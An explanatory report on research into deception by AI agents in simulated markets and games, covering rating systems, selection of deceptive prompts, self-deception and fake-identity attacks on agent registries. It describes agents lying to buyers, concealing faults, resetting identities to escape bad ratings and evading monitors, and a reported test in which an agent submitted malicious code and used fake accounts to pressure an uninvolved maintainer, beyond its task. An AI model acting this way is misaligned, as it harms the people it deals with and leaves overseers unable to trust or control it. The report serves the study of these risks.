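The experiment can't show how much the ratings affected lying, because every version of the market had them. Buyers could also afford everything on sale and bought all of it, so ratings had no effect on sales or prices. A seller could spend its budget on nine poor products and earn $54 by lying about them, or on four good ones and earn $16. A seller that understood this and cared only about profit would have lied about everything. GPT-4o lied much less than that, perhaps because its instructions said that a higher rating might attract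 more buyers. Believing that reputation matters may be enough to make an agent lie less, at least until it learns that its reputation has no effect.

Sellers exploited weaknesses in the rating system. They reset their identities to clear bad ratings 10.6 times per run, or about once per seller. With ratings only, their reasoning also turned more to deception in the last three rounds, when they had little future business left to lose.

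Lei and colleagues also interviewed the sellers during the game. Every seller said it would sell poor goods in a final round, and 63% said they would reset their identity to escape bad reviews. These answers are weaker evidence than the sellers' conduct. Each question offered a choice between an exploitative option and an honest one, which may have suggested ideas the sellers hadn't had. The question about resetting identities described the seller as having many bad reviews for fraud, even if it had none. Another asked about cutting prices to win a good reputation, although sellers couldn't set prices.

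The penalty alone doesn't explain why false claims fell when sellers could post deposits. Deposits were optional, and since everything sold, a seller could have lied without one and kept the full $6. Lei and colleagues also tested whether pressure would encourage cheating, by opening a message channel between sellers and posting a warning there about rising fees, a price war or a debt. With ratings only, false claims fell to between 7 and 10 per run, a larger drop than the deposits had produced. GPT-4o seems to have responded to how the researchers described the situation at least as much as to what it could earn.

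### Announcements that agents planned to break

Asking agents for their plans before they speak is one way to tell a lie from a change of mind. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this in *When Agents Lie* with GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama 4 Maverick. Groups of five agents played six games for ten rounds each. In every round, each agent wrote a private plan, announced an action to the group and then chose what to do. Afterwards it gave each of the others a trust score from 1 to 5, which it saw when planning the next round.

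In the diner's dilemma, for example, five diners split a bill equally. If all order the cheap dish, each ends 3 ahead, and if all order the expensive one, each ends 2 ahead. If only one orders the expensive dish, that diner ends 6.80 ahead and the others each end 1.80 ahead. Each diner therefore gains by persuading the others to order the cheap dish.

The table shows how often agents broke their announcements in the first and last rounds, when all five agents ran on the same model.

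| Game | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diner's dilemma | 90% → 92% | 100% → 21% | 96% → 98% |
| El Farol bar (going out pays only if fewer than half go) | 46% → 43% | 39% → 27% | 100% → 99% |
| Tragedy of the commons (overfishing ruins a shared lake) | 86% → 71% | 95% → 41% | 31% → 7% |
| Volunteer's dilemma (one must give up a reward or all lose) | 10% → 33% | 60% → 58% | 98% → 70% |
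| Public goods (all share what each contributes) | 97% → 5% | 100% → 8% | 89% → 90% |
| Weakest link (the lowest effort sets everyone's reward) | 57% → 11% | 0% → 0% | 72% → 10% |

In the games where agents broke their announcements most often, they had usually planned privately to do so. Nearly all of GPT-5.2's broken announcements in the diner's dilemma were planned, but only 4.5% were in the volunteer's dilemma, where most look like changes of mind after hearing from the others.

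The share of announcements that agents broke fell by more than ten percentage points in ten of the 18 combinations of model and game. The trust scores may have contributed, but there was no comparison group without them, and agents also saw everyone's announcements, actions and earnings after each round.

More truthful agents were not necessarily more cooperative. In the diner's dilemma, Claude agents broke 100% of their announcements in the first round and 6% in the second, but they still earned 2 each, the payoff when everyone orders the expensive dish. When one Claude agent joined four GPT-5.2 agents, both models usually began by announcing the cheap dish and ordering the expensive one, but by the fourth round they were truthfully announcing the expensive dish. Their trust in one another rose from about 1.3 to 4.0, although they were treating each other no better. A lie that nobody believes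 gains the liar nothing, so even an agent that cares only about its payoff may as well tell the truth.

Llama, by contrast, announced the expensive dish and ordered the cheap one almost every time when it played in groups of its own. Nearly all these announcements were false, but they hurt nobody, since all five agents earned close to 3. When a single Llama agent played with four Claude agents, it earned 0.02 per round while the Claude agents averaged 2.62. Llama tended to order the cheap dish when the others announced that they would, and Claude ordered the expensive dish whatever Llama announced.

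*The Structure of Deception* (Shi, 2026), a thesis that includes these experiments, reports that Llama's trust in the Claude agents rose from 2.08 to 3.27 while they were exploiting Llama. Claude's announcements had become more consistent, and Llama seems to have treated this consistency as a sign of trustworthiness. An agent can evidently earn a reputation for keeping its word while treating its partners badly.

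### Deception by silence

Agents in these games had to announce something, but those in *What Game-Theoretic Benchmarks Miss*, by Shi, Zhang and colleagues, could stay silent. Four agents running on GPT-5.4 gather food and water for a settlement, which dies if either runs out. Each agent sees only what happens in its own region and has a private one-sentence goal. In some groups all the goals favour the settlement's survival, in some they all compete with it, and in others they are mixed. The instructions never mention deception, honesty or strategy.

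According to Shi, the researchers identified deception by using fixed rules to compare each message with a log of what the sender had seen. A language model then compared the sender's private plan with what the sender then said, to decide whether any deception was planned. The table shows the results for two kinds of group. A turn is one agent's part in one round, and the last column is the sum of the two before it.

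| Agents' goals | Misleading messages | Turns with unplanned deception | Turns with planned deception | Turns with either |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared | 28.65% | 20.10% | 4.75% | 24.85% |
| Competitive | 21.65% | 6.15% | 24.65% | 30.80% |

Agents with shared goals were more deceptive when judged by their messages, but competitive agents were more deceptive when judged by their turns. The rankings differ because agents who planned to deceive mostly did so by withholding information. Between 61% and 93% of the turns with planned deception, depending on the agents' goals, contained no misleading message. In these turns, which a count of false sentences would miss, the agent planned to keep something from the others, such as a supply of water it had found.

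Such silence may not always be deceptive, since an agent that doesn't report its discoveries misleads others only if they expect it to. Some of the misleading messages may also have been mistakes, because agents received summaries of only the previous two rounds and could misremember what they had seen earlier. False claims became two to seven times as common from the early rounds to the late ones, as the settlement's supplies ran down. An agent with a shared goal had little to gain by inventing a discovery, so bad memory or guesswork is at least as plausible an explanation as deceit.

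These agents had no formal reputations, but their silence suggests a weakness in records like the one Bhandary and colleagues used. An agent that never makes a false statement keeps a perfect record, whatever it conceals. Penalising only false statements could therefore teach a laptop seller to stop mentioning batteries. A buyer can guard against this by asking directly about faults, because the seller must then disclose them, refuse to answer or tell a lie that may later be discovered.

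### Trust over a long project

Lies can also build on one another over many tasks. In *LH-Deception*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had 11 models act as consultants to a start-up. Each model had up to three attempts at each of 14 linked tasks. A second agent supervised the work and kept a trust score between −1 and 1. Random events added pressure, such as investors threatening to withdraw $500,000 unless they received a report within two weeks. Afterwards, a language-model auditor read the whole history and marked each interaction in which the consultant had fabricated, concealed or evaded something.

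The auditor found deception in 21% of Claude Sonnet 4's interactions, the lowest rate, and in 79% of DeepSeek V3-0324's, the highest. The more deceptive models earned less trust. DeepSeek V3-0324's average trust score was below −0.75, while Gemini 2.5 Pro, with deception in 25% of interactions, kept a high score. All 11 models date from 2024 or 2025, and current models may behave differently.

This pattern suggests that supervisors noticed much of the deception, but it doesn't prove that deception caused the loss of trust. The supervisor and the auditor both judged the same work, and careless work with invented figures would look bad to both. The experiment also doesn't show whether the risk of losing trust deters lying. A task ended when the supervisor was satisfied with the work or the attempts ran out, so losing trust had no direct penalty. Consultants often ignored the supervisor's complaints.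 In one case, the supervisor repeatedly told Gemini 2.5 Pro to cite its sources more precisely, but it kept citing them wrongly while claiming to have absorbed the requirement.

Xu and colleagues also found "chains of deception", in which an agent first strays slightly from its instructions and, if nobody corrects it, eventually makes things up. The auditor found 7.1% more deception when it could read the history up to each point than when it judged only the step immediately after each event. Some of the additional cases were omissions or false statements that came several turns later. A rating left straight after each sale could miss these too.

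### Problems in measuring lies

When a language model judges which statements are lies, its errors can distort the results. Suppose an agent lies in 5% of its statements, and the judge catches 80% of lies but also flags 10% of honest statements. The judge will flag 13.5% of all statements, and about 70% of those will be honest. Xu and colleagues checked their auditor against human judgements, but this check only works for lies that people can recognise. A model that became better at lying might therefore have a lower measured deception rate. *Language-Action Decoupling* cites evidence that language-model monitors become much less reliable when the agent knows about the monitoring.

 

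Private plans are uncertain evidence of intent. Shi and colleagues acknowledge in *When Agents Lie* that a plan is more text from the model and may not reflect what produced its action. The study also required agents to write down what they would do, what they would announce and how they would react to the others, which may have encouraged planned deception by suggesting that their actions could differ from their announcements.

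Shi also tested nine models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, in one-off versions of the same games without a planning stage. The researchers wrote the agents' promises for them, and the agents broke 56.6% of these. GPT-5.1 rated how far each agent's reasoning acknowledged the broken promise. Most of the models usually didn't acknowledge it at all. The two experiments used different models, so the planning stage may not explain the whole contrast. It is also doubtful whether breaking a promise that somebody else wrote is a lie.

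One solution is to report a mismatch between what an agent says and what it does without calling it a lie. *Language-Action Decoupling* (2026) compares an agent's written reviews of others with how it allocates resources, and does not claim that the agent meant to deceive anyone.

Instructions can also encourage the behaviour that researchers are looking for. The agents in *When Agents Lie* were told to make strategic decisions that maximised their outcome, and the sellers in TruthMarketTwin had profit as their sole objective. Zhu and colleagues' agents, some of which lied about refusing to help, had similar instructions. Explicit permission to lie raised the lie rate in the sustainability game by about half, and in *Evolving Deception* (2026) it made bidding agents lie more without winning more often.

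The settlement experiment avoided this problem, and GPT-5.4 still sent misleading messages. But an agent's lies are harder to distinguish from its mistakes when it has no clear reason to lie.

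## What spreads when successful agents are copied?

In most of these experiments, an agent kept the same model and the same instructions however well or badly it did. In a real market, the owner of a failing agent will replace it, probably with one more like the agents that are doing well. Owners can switch to a model that earns more for other people, or copy a successful agent's prompt. They can also let an agent rewrite its own instructions after each win or loss. A model's developer can train it on outcomes, which makes whatever the model did before a success more likely.

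These routes can produce dishonest agents even if nobody wants them. Suppose 1% of laptop sellers use a prompt that happens to make their agents hide faults, and other sellers copy each of them 10% more often than they copy a seller with the usual prompt, because the fault-hiding prompt brings in more money. The ratio of sellers with this prompt to sellers with the usual one starts at 1 to 99 and grows by 10% with each round of copying, so half of sellers use it after about 48 rounds. If sellers revise their prompts every week, that takes less than a year.

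### Does selection favour deceivers?

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that natural selection will shape AI agents whatever their developers intend. Selection requires only that agents differ, that later agents inherit features of earlier ones, and that some features lead to more copies than others. Hendrycks expects companies to give their agents rules of varying strictness. An agent told never to get caught breaking the law has all the options of one told never to break it, and it can also commit a profitable crime when it is unlikely to be caught.

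As in the earlier arithmetic, the extra freedom helps only agents that judge risk well. But selection would also favour the liars that misjudge risk least.

Hendrycks doubts that training and testing can remove all deception. Volkswagen, for example, installed software that reduced its cars' emissions only during official tests. Human societies have punished aggression and deceit for thousands of generations without eliminating either. The anthropologist Christopher Boehm thinks both persist because predatory people usually restrain themselves when they might be punished.

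Suppose a company tests 1,000 candidate agents on 50 dealings each. Of these agents, 900 are honest, 90 lie in one dealing out of ten, and 10 lie only when they are sure nobody is checking. Nearly all of the 90 will lie at least once and fail. The honest agents and the 10 careful liars will pass, so the careful liars will make up about 1% of the agents that remain. More tests of the same kind won't reduce that share, which is the same as the liars' starting share in the example of the copied prompt.

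An inspector who could read an agent's beliefs might catch the careful liars. Hendrycks argues that selection would then favour agents that sincerely believe their harmful plans are harmless, much as Trivers proposed for animals. The evidence offered comes from people, such as a survey in which 94% of academics placed themselves in the top half of their field, and doesn't show that AI systems deceive themselves.

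Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, reply that Hendrycks's three conditions apply to lapdogs as well as to wolves. Breeders have made many dogs meek by killing aggressive ones or preventing them from reproducing. The result of selection therefore depends on who controls reproduction and what they want. People currently decide which AI systems to develop and release, and they have reason to discard deceitful ones. Boudry and Friederich don't conclude that such systems must be safe, since "everything depends on the desires of the breeders" and people also breed fighting dogs.

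Boudry and Friederich also consider an agent that hides its selfishness in order to pass selection. They object that the agent must already be selfish to want to do this, so the argument comes close to assuming its conclusion. For deception to evolve in the usual Darwinian way, it would have to build up over many generations without the designers noticing and selecting against it. Boudry and Friederich know of no compelling reason to expect that.

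This reply works better for a careful developer than for a market. The breeder of a sales agent is its owner, who wants sales and may never learn how the agent made them. Boudry and Friederich quote a passage from Darwin that raises a further difficulty: a breeder "can act only on external and visible characters". Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, argue similarly that people have to judge complex AI systems by their behaviour, so even controlled breeding can miss rare but catastrophic failures. For example, an agent that deceives in one dealing out of 1,000 has an 82% chance of completing 200 test dealings without a lie.

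The charge of circularity also applies only to agents that plan to deceive the people selecting them. If a random change to a prompt makes an agent lie more often about things buyers can't check, and the agent earns more as a result, owners may copy the prompt whether or not the agent knows that anyone is selecting it.

### Ten generations of the donation game

*Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2025; first released in 2024) describes an early experiment on copying. Twelve agents running on the same model each wrote a strategy and then played 12 rounds of a donation game. Donors decided how much of their resources to give, and recipients received twice that amount. Before deciding, a donor saw what the recipient had given in its last turn as donor, and to whom. The donor also saw what the agent that received that donation had given before that, and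 so on for up to three steps.

The six agents with the most resources survived to the next generation, and six new agents read the survivors' strategies before writing their own. Vallinder and Hughes repeated this for ten generations and ran the experiment five times with each of three models that are now old.

Cooperation tended to rise over the generations with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, fell consistently with GPT-4o, and showed no overall trend with Gemini 1.5 Flash. Claude's agents were more generous from the start. In the best run for each model, the more generous agents were more likely to survive in six of Claude's ten generations but only two of GPT-4o's. The same selection rule can therefore spread generosity in one population but not in another, depending on how agents treat generous ones.

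The experiment can't show how much of the change came from selection. New agents read the survivors' strategies and then wrote their own rather than copying them. If Claude tended to write a slightly more generous strategy than the ones it had read, donations would have risen even if the survivors had been chosen at random. Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, point out that Vallinder and Hughes acknowledged this problem but had no control group to address it.

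Nor does the experiment say anything about lying. Donors saw accurate records, and no agent had to give an account of itself.

### A market for arithmetic

Pilgrim and colleagues included such a control in a much simpler market. In each run, 20 agents answered one arithmetic question per round for 25 rounds, typically finding the difference between two products of five-digit numbers. All the agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 with extended thinking turned off and differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before each task. The researchers never told them how the market worked, whether their answers were right or that they could go bankrupt. The agents had no memory of earlier rounds.

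Each agent started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for any answer. In one version of the market, a wrong answer brought a fine of 500. In another, there was no fine, but agents paid 1 unit for every token (a word or piece of a word) they wrote. An agent whose balance fell below zero left the market. To replace it, the researchers picked one of the five most profitable survivors at random and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 rewrite its prompt "with variation".

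In the control condition, no agent earned or paid anything. The researchers removed two agents at random each round and replaced them with rewritten copies of other randomly chosen agents. They ran each condition ten times. The table shows the averages in the first and last rounds.

| Condition | Correct answers | Tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|
| Errors fined | 37% → 94% | 312 → 443 |
| Tokens priced | 37% → 10% | 309 → 160 |
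| No selection | 38% → 67% | 310 → 383 |

When errors carried a fine, an agent needed to be right 80% of the time to break even. The average agent at the start lost 215 per round, so it would have gone bankrupt within about five rounds. When tokens had a price, an agent had to write fewer than 100 to break even. The average agent was still losing 60 per round when the experiment ended, so selection still favoured shorter answers.

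The surviving prompts show how the agents had changed. When errors were fined, prompts included instructions to work step by step and check calculations. When tokens had a price, one prompt began "You are a silent calculator" and another contained the words "Silence is mandatory". In eight of the ten runs with priced tokens, all the final agents descended from a single founder.

In the control, which had no selection, accuracy still rose by 29 percentage points, about half the rise in the market that fined errors. With only ten runs, this could have been chance, but the rewriting may also have tended to add instructions to reason carefully. Pilgrim and colleagues attribute the two changes in accuracy and the fall in token use to selection, but not the rise in token use where errors were fined, because it wasn't significantly larger than in the control. Rewriting could also explain part of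 the trends that Vallinder and Hughes found.

### Is honesty tied to anything that markets reward?

The most important result is the fall in accuracy to 10%, because it was a side effect. The market rewarded short answers, and agents that wrote less also got more sums wrong. Across the 1,751 agents in the experiment, the correlation between accuracy and token use was 0.82. Biologists call characteristics that vary together in this way correlated traits.

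If selection raises the average of the rewarded trait by one standard deviation, and copies inherit both that trait and another faithfully, the average of the other trait moves by r standard deviations, where r is the correlation between the two. Selection on sales would therefore make agents more honest if honest agents tended to sell more, and less honest if they tended to sell less, even if no buyer ever thought about honesty.

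Pilgrim and colleagues didn't measure honesty, and its correlation with other traits probably varies between markets. An agent that checks its facts makes fewer false claims, so fining agents for errors may also spread truthful answers about things buyers can verify. Charging for tokens could have the opposite effect, because the shortest description of a worn laptop leaves out the wear. In the settlement experiment with GPT-5.4, agents that planned to deceive often did so by staying silent.

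Training for approval seems to carry a worse risk. In *Moloch's Bargain* (2025), El and Zou fine-tuned models (trained them further) to compete for an audience's approval. Pilgrim and colleagues say that these models also behaved more harmfully, and they cite work by Sharma and others in which optimising for human approval made models more sycophantic (inclined to tell people what they want to hear) and less accurate. An audience can reward only what it likes, and that may include false claims. Yang and colleagues' simulated buyers, for example, liked invented product features.

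Changes made by training are also harder to inspect than changes to a prompt. An owner who reads "Silence is mandatory" in an agent's prompt can guess why the agent has become less accurate, but fine-tuning changes the numbers inside the model, which nobody can read that way.

Whether copying successful agents spreads real honesty depends on how strongly telling the truth when others can check correlates with telling it when they can't. A market that rewards visible truthfulness will spread both if the same simple habit produces both, but only the visible kind if agents can easily do one without the other.

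The closest available evidence comes from Zhu and colleagues' donation game, which measured how much models helped when told to be selfish. Across the eight models, the correlation between helping with gossip and helping without it was only about 0.2, and it becomes negative if GPT-4o Mini is excluded. Copies of one model with slightly different prompts might show a closer link than these separate models did.

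### Agents that rewrite their own instructions

An agent that revises its own instructions can look for changes that help it win instead of waiting for one to arise by chance. *Evolving Deception* tests this in a simulated market for contracts called the Bidding Arena. In one of its 50 scenarios, a clothing brand needs an online shop within 14 days for at most $5,000. One bidder would charge $3,500 but needs 21 days, while the other could finish in 10 days but would charge at least $6,500. Neither can meet both requirements, so each has a reason to lie about the one it misses.

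The client, played by GPT-4o, sees only what the bidders write. A second copy of GPT-4o, the auditor, compares each statement with the bidder's true profile. After a session of five rounds, a bidder learns whether it won and what the client thought. It then reflects on its strategy and rewrites its instructions.

The table shows results for bidders whose instructions neither allowed nor forbade deception.

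| Model | Contracts won, before → after revision | Turns with a false claim, before → after revision |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 6% → 48% | 64% → 78% |
| Qwen3-Max-Preview | 8% → 44% | 52% → 68% |
| Grok 4 | 10% → 40% | 36% → 48% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4% → 36% | 54% → 70% |
| Kimi K2 | 2% → 32% | 44% → 56% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 4% → 20% | 40% → 60% |

After revising its instructions, every model won more contracts and lied in more of its turns. The lies seem to have been deliberate. In a smaller test that allowed deception, Gemini explicitly chose it in its reflections 80% of the time and Qwen 60%, although nothing in the request to reflect had suggested lying. Human experts who reviewed 50 sessions agreed with 96% of the client's choices, so those choices weren't peculiar to GPT-4o.

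The starting win rates are puzzling, however, because the client had to choose one of two bidders, so their win rates should add up to 100%. Qwen won only 8% of contracts as the first bidder and 4% as the second, and the other models' figures are similarly low. *Evolving Deception* does not explain this. If evenly matched bidders started out winning about half the time, none of the win rates in the table would be an improvement.

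The researchers also steered some agents towards honesty or deception. Those steered towards honesty received advice not to lie because "being caught will ruin your reputation", although the arena had no reputations. With this advice, Gemini won every contract. But the auditor still found false claims in about 40% of these agents' turns, and Gemini and Kimi made more false claims per session than agents revising without guidance. The results therefore show how agents do when they concentrate their lies in fewer turns, and are little guide to how a truthful bidder would do.

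*Evolving Deception* also concludes that deceptive strategies transfer better to new situations. When Qwen applied a strategy developed in one scenario to nine others, it won all nine after steering towards deception and six after steering towards honesty, a difference of only three scenarios.

#### Did the agents stop recognising their lies?

Agents that revised their instructions freely, or with advice to be honest, recognised all of their own lies that the auditor found. When steered towards deception, Gemini agents recognised 67% of theirs and Qwen agents 70%, and neither ever labelled an honest statement as a lie. The researchers interpret the missed lies as rationalisation and possibly self-deception.

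A simpler explanation is that the researchers had told these agents that deceptive tactics were authorised and encouraged. An agent might not count a permitted tactic as misconduct, just as a poker player might not count a bluff as a lie. Some of the agents' comments fit this explanation. Qwen, for instance, wrote that it had withheld information but was strictly following its instructions to win.

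Self-deception couldn't have helped bidders in this arena anyway. Von Hippel and Trivers argue that believing one's own story helps because it lowers the chance of exposure. The client here never exposed anyone, so a bidder that knew it was lying was as safe as one that believed its own claims.

#### Is deception evolutionarily stable?

*Evolving Deception* calls deception an evolutionarily stable strategy, meaning that once nearly every agent uses it, no rare alternative does better. Testing this would have required a population of deceptive bidders and a few honest ones that could spread if they won more. In the arena, only one of the two bidders revised its instructions, and it did so once. The results show that lying more can be a good response to one fixed opponent, but they don't show what would happen after every bidder had learned to do it. A client that heard every bidder promise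 14 days for $5,000 might stop believing such promises.

The client also never finds out that a winning bidder lied, and the bidder never needs its trust again, so the right-hand side of the condition for lying, g > δpL, is zero. The researchers acknowledge that the arena leaves out long-term reputation, which could easily reverse the result. Suppose each contract brings a profit of $1,000, and that a liar wins 60% of its bids while an honest bidder wins 30%. The liar then averages $600 per bid and the honest bidder $300. But a client whose shop opens a week late knows that the bidder lied about its schedule. If each exposed lie costs the liar more than $500 in later business, the honest bidder does better.

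A lie the client could never discover, such as one about how carefully a developer tested the code, would keep its advantage. The arena is closer to those cases than to missed deadlines.

### When users copy one another

In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) simulated users who switch models and prompts. Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini each wrote hundreds of strategies for three games and translated them into code. Half the prompts asked for a strategy that served the group, and half for one that served the agent itself. The simulation then assigned the strategies to 512 users, who played in random groups.

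After each generation, every user compared results with another user chosen at random. If the two had done equally well, the user copied the other's model and type of prompt half the time. If the other had received the highest possible payoff and the user the lowest, the chance rose to 73%. Users therefore copied success only slightly more often than failure. They learned which model and type of prompt had produced the other user's strategy, but not what the strategy did.

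The table shows averages for the last 100 of 2,000 generations. Welfare runs from 0% for the worst possible group result to 100% for the best.

| Game | Group-minded users, groups of 4 | Group-minded users, groups of 64 | Welfare, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 40% | 11% | 65% | 4% |
| Collective risk (at least half must contribute) | 18% | 9% | 57% | 23% |
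| Common pool (overuse destroys a shared resource) | 56% | 19% | 91% | 15% |

Selfish prompts took over in the large groups, and almost everyone ended up worse off. In the public goods game, each contribution is doubled and shared equally among the group. A player who contributes 1 gets back 0.50 in a group of 4, but only about 0.03 in a group of 64. Small groups also sometimes consist entirely of group-minded users, who then do well enough for others to copy them. If half of all users are group-minded, this happens in one out of 16 groups of 4, but almost never in groups of 64.

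Players in these games saw only how many others had cooperated in the previous round, not who they were, and nobody could build a reputation or choose a partner. The study therefore shows what copying can do without those pressures, and Willis and colleagues suggest reputation as one possible remedy. Copying can also spread cooperation if something else makes cooperating profitable, as happened when Tewolde and colleagues simulated selection among agents that could sign contracts.

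Selection had a very different effect in *Why Are We Moral?* (Zhou, Tang and colleagues, 2025), where agents could recognise and remember one another. Eight agents running on GPT-5-mini lived as hunter-gatherers who could hunt together, share food, rob, fight and have children. Their prompts made two of them care about everyone, two only about those who cared in return, two only about their families and two only about themselves. Children inherited their parents' type.

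In four runs, the researchers hid these types, so agents had to infer them from behaviour. At least one agent that cared about everyone survived to the end of each run, but no selfish agent did. Agents that helped only those who cared in return survived in two runs. These conditional helpers sometimes mistook cooperative agents for selfish ones and so lost useful partners, whereas nobody could misread the agents that helped everyone.

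Four runs are too few to establish how often each type would win, and the selfish agents were bad at passing as cooperative. They robbed and fought, so others soon identified them. The agents that cared only about their families appeared cooperative until others had dealt with them long enough to notice whom they helped, and they survived in two of the four runs.

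## Can AI agents know whom they are dealing with and what that agent wants?

The hunter-gatherers in Zhou and colleagues' simulation kept one name and one character for life, so an agent that remembered a robber knew whom to avoid. Agents in real markets are harder to recognise. An owner can rename an agent, rewrite its prompt or switch it to another model overnight, and can run a thousand copies of it. A record of 400 honest sales therefore helps a buyer only if the agent still uses the model and prompt that produced them.

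| Record attaches to | What a buyer can learn from it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| The account | How sales under this name went | The owner can sell the account, or drop it after bad reviews |
| The model | Habits common to all agents that use the model | Two sellers can give the same model opposite instructions |
| The prompt | What the owner told the agent to do | Owners seldom publish prompts and can change them at any time |
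| The owner | Who profits from a lie and who could pay compensation | One owner can run very different agents, or start a new company |

A record attached to the model also spreads the penalty for lying across every seller that uses the model. Suppose a lie gains a laptop seller 50 and, once exposed, costs sellers a total of 1,000 in lost business. If 100 equally large sellers use the same model and buyers blame the model, the liar loses only 10, which is less than it gained. The model's developer has a stronger reason to prevent the lie, because its income depends on all 100 sellers. A record attached to the owner puts the whole loss on the liar, as long as the owner can't easily take a new identity.

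### What cheap names do to newcomers

*The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) models what happens when players can freely replace a name that has a bad reputation with a new one. In each round, players are paired at random to play a prisoner's dilemma. Two cooperators earn 1 each and two defectors earn 0, while a lone defector earns 2 and its partner loses 1. A share α of the players leaves each round, and the same number of new players arrives. Everyone can see how players have acted under each name.

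If names are permanent, players can sustain full cooperation by refusing to cooperate for one round with anyone who has just cheated. If players can change names freely, a cheat can gain 1 point, change its name and be treated like an honest newcomer. Players could deter this by threatening to stop all cooperation after any defection, but then one mistake or one malicious player would end cooperation for everyone.

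The workable answer is to let established players sometimes cheat newcomers, who cooperate with them anyway. Suppose 10% of players leave each round. An established player that cheats gains 1 now and has a 90% chance of being in the market next round, under a new name. To deter it, the next round must be worth at least 1/0.9, or 1.11, less to a newcomer than to an established player. That requires established players to cheat newcomers about 58% of the time. A newcomer then loses 0.05 on average in its first round, while an established player earns 1.06.

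The average payoff per round is

1 − α/(2 − α),

which is 0.95 here, compared with 1 when names are permanent. At a turnover of 25% it falls to 0.86. Friedman and Resnick prove that in a large population where players occasionally make mistakes, no equilibrium does noticeably better. Honest newcomers suffer for something they haven't done, because nobody can distinguish them from returning cheats.

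Newcomers to real markets face milder penalties. On eBay, new sellers may have to accept lower prices, and new buyers may have to wait while the seller checks that their payment has cleared. A market for AI agents probably needs similar penalties, because the GPT-4o sellers in Lei and colleagues' market each changed identity about once per run, which cleared their bad ratings.

A market can charge an entry fee for each name instead, but a fee high enough to deter a rich cheat may keep out poor honest sellers. Friedman and Resnick prefer an intermediary that issues each person only one special name per market. With suitable encryption, the intermediary can check that an applicant hasn't already had one without learning which name the applicant will use. Anyone who trades without a special name then looks as if they may want to escape a bad record. For AI agents, the intermediary would have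 to apply the limit to each owner, since an owner can make as many agents as it likes.

### Fake identities that vouch for one another

If new names are free, one owner can also use many at once. Fifty invented customers can praise a laptop seller, praise one another and complain about the seller's rivals. Computer scientists call this a Sybil attack. It defeats the safeguard of asking several gossips, because fifty accounts with one owner are a single source.

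An AI agent has already used fake accounts to pressure a real person. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing the cybersecurity skills of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, whose task was to retrieve a piece of data from a simulated network. AISI (2026) reports in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* that the agent submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer had no connection with the test, and no real-world harm resulted. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) explains that AISI had left internet access on and that the model's usual cyber safeguards were off. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of the 43 runs.

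One defence is to limit how much trust a group of accounts can receive from outside it. *AgentValve* (2026), a proposal for authorising payments between agents, applies this idea to a network in which agents extend limited amounts of trust to one another. Suppose honest agents are willing to risk a total of $200 on a seller and its associates. The seller can create 1,000 more associates and have them vouch for one another without limit, but honest agents still risk only $200. This caps the damage without identifying the fakes, but it also leaves honest newcomers with little trust until an established agent risks trusting them.

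### Registries for agents

Several organisations are building registries where agents can look each other up. De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis (2025) proposed *ERC-8004*, a standard for recording agents' identities and reputations on a blockchain (a shared ledger that no single organisation controls). The first registries opened on the Ethereum blockchain in January 2026.

In Ethereum's *ERC-8004* specification, an agent's identity is a token that its owner can transfer to somebody else, and the owner can also change the file that describes the agent. A good record can therefore pass to a new owner with a different AI model and different plans. Friedman and Resnick mention an economic model by Steven Tadelis in which skilled players sell their names to less skilled ones, which makes a name a weaker but still useful signal of skill.

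Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, examined every registration and review on three blockchains up to 13 May 2026. Owners had registered more than 170,000 agents, but most entries were placeholders.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid description and a declared service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
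| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Reviewers flagged as coordinated fakes | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents left with no valid feedback once flagged reviews are removed | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

Reputations in the registries are easy to fake. An owner can't rate its own agent from its registered account, but it can open other accounts and use those. Reviewers don't have to show that they dealt with the agent, and according to AgentValve's summary of the study, more than 98% of reviews have neither a declared proof of payment nor a link to a task. Xiong and colleagues estimate that the median cost of faking or destroying a reputation is 5.5 cents on Ethereum and less than half a cent on the other two blockchains.

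Averaging makes this worse, because the deployed registries accept scores of almost any size. If an agent has n ratings with an average of m, a single rating of

(n + 1)τ − nm

moves its average to τ. For example, a cheat with nine ratings averaging 40 can reach 90 with one rating of 540. A rival could equally bring down the most-reviewed agent, which had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9, to zero with one rating of about −155,000. A buyer's software can discard absurd scores, but it can't restore a common scale. Some reviewers rate out of 5 and others out of 100 under the same label, and some record an agent's revenue in dollars. Agents registered on more than one blockchain had scores that showed no significant correlation.

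The specification includes a warning that fake identities can inflate reputations, and its designers expect other services to judge which reviewers deserve trust. Xiong and colleagues found that those services don't exist yet. ERC-8004 also provides for a registry of independent checks on agents' work, but it wasn't operating on any of the three blockchains in May. *A dataset of early blockchain-registered AI agents on Ethereum* (2026) leaves out this registry because the registry held too little to study.

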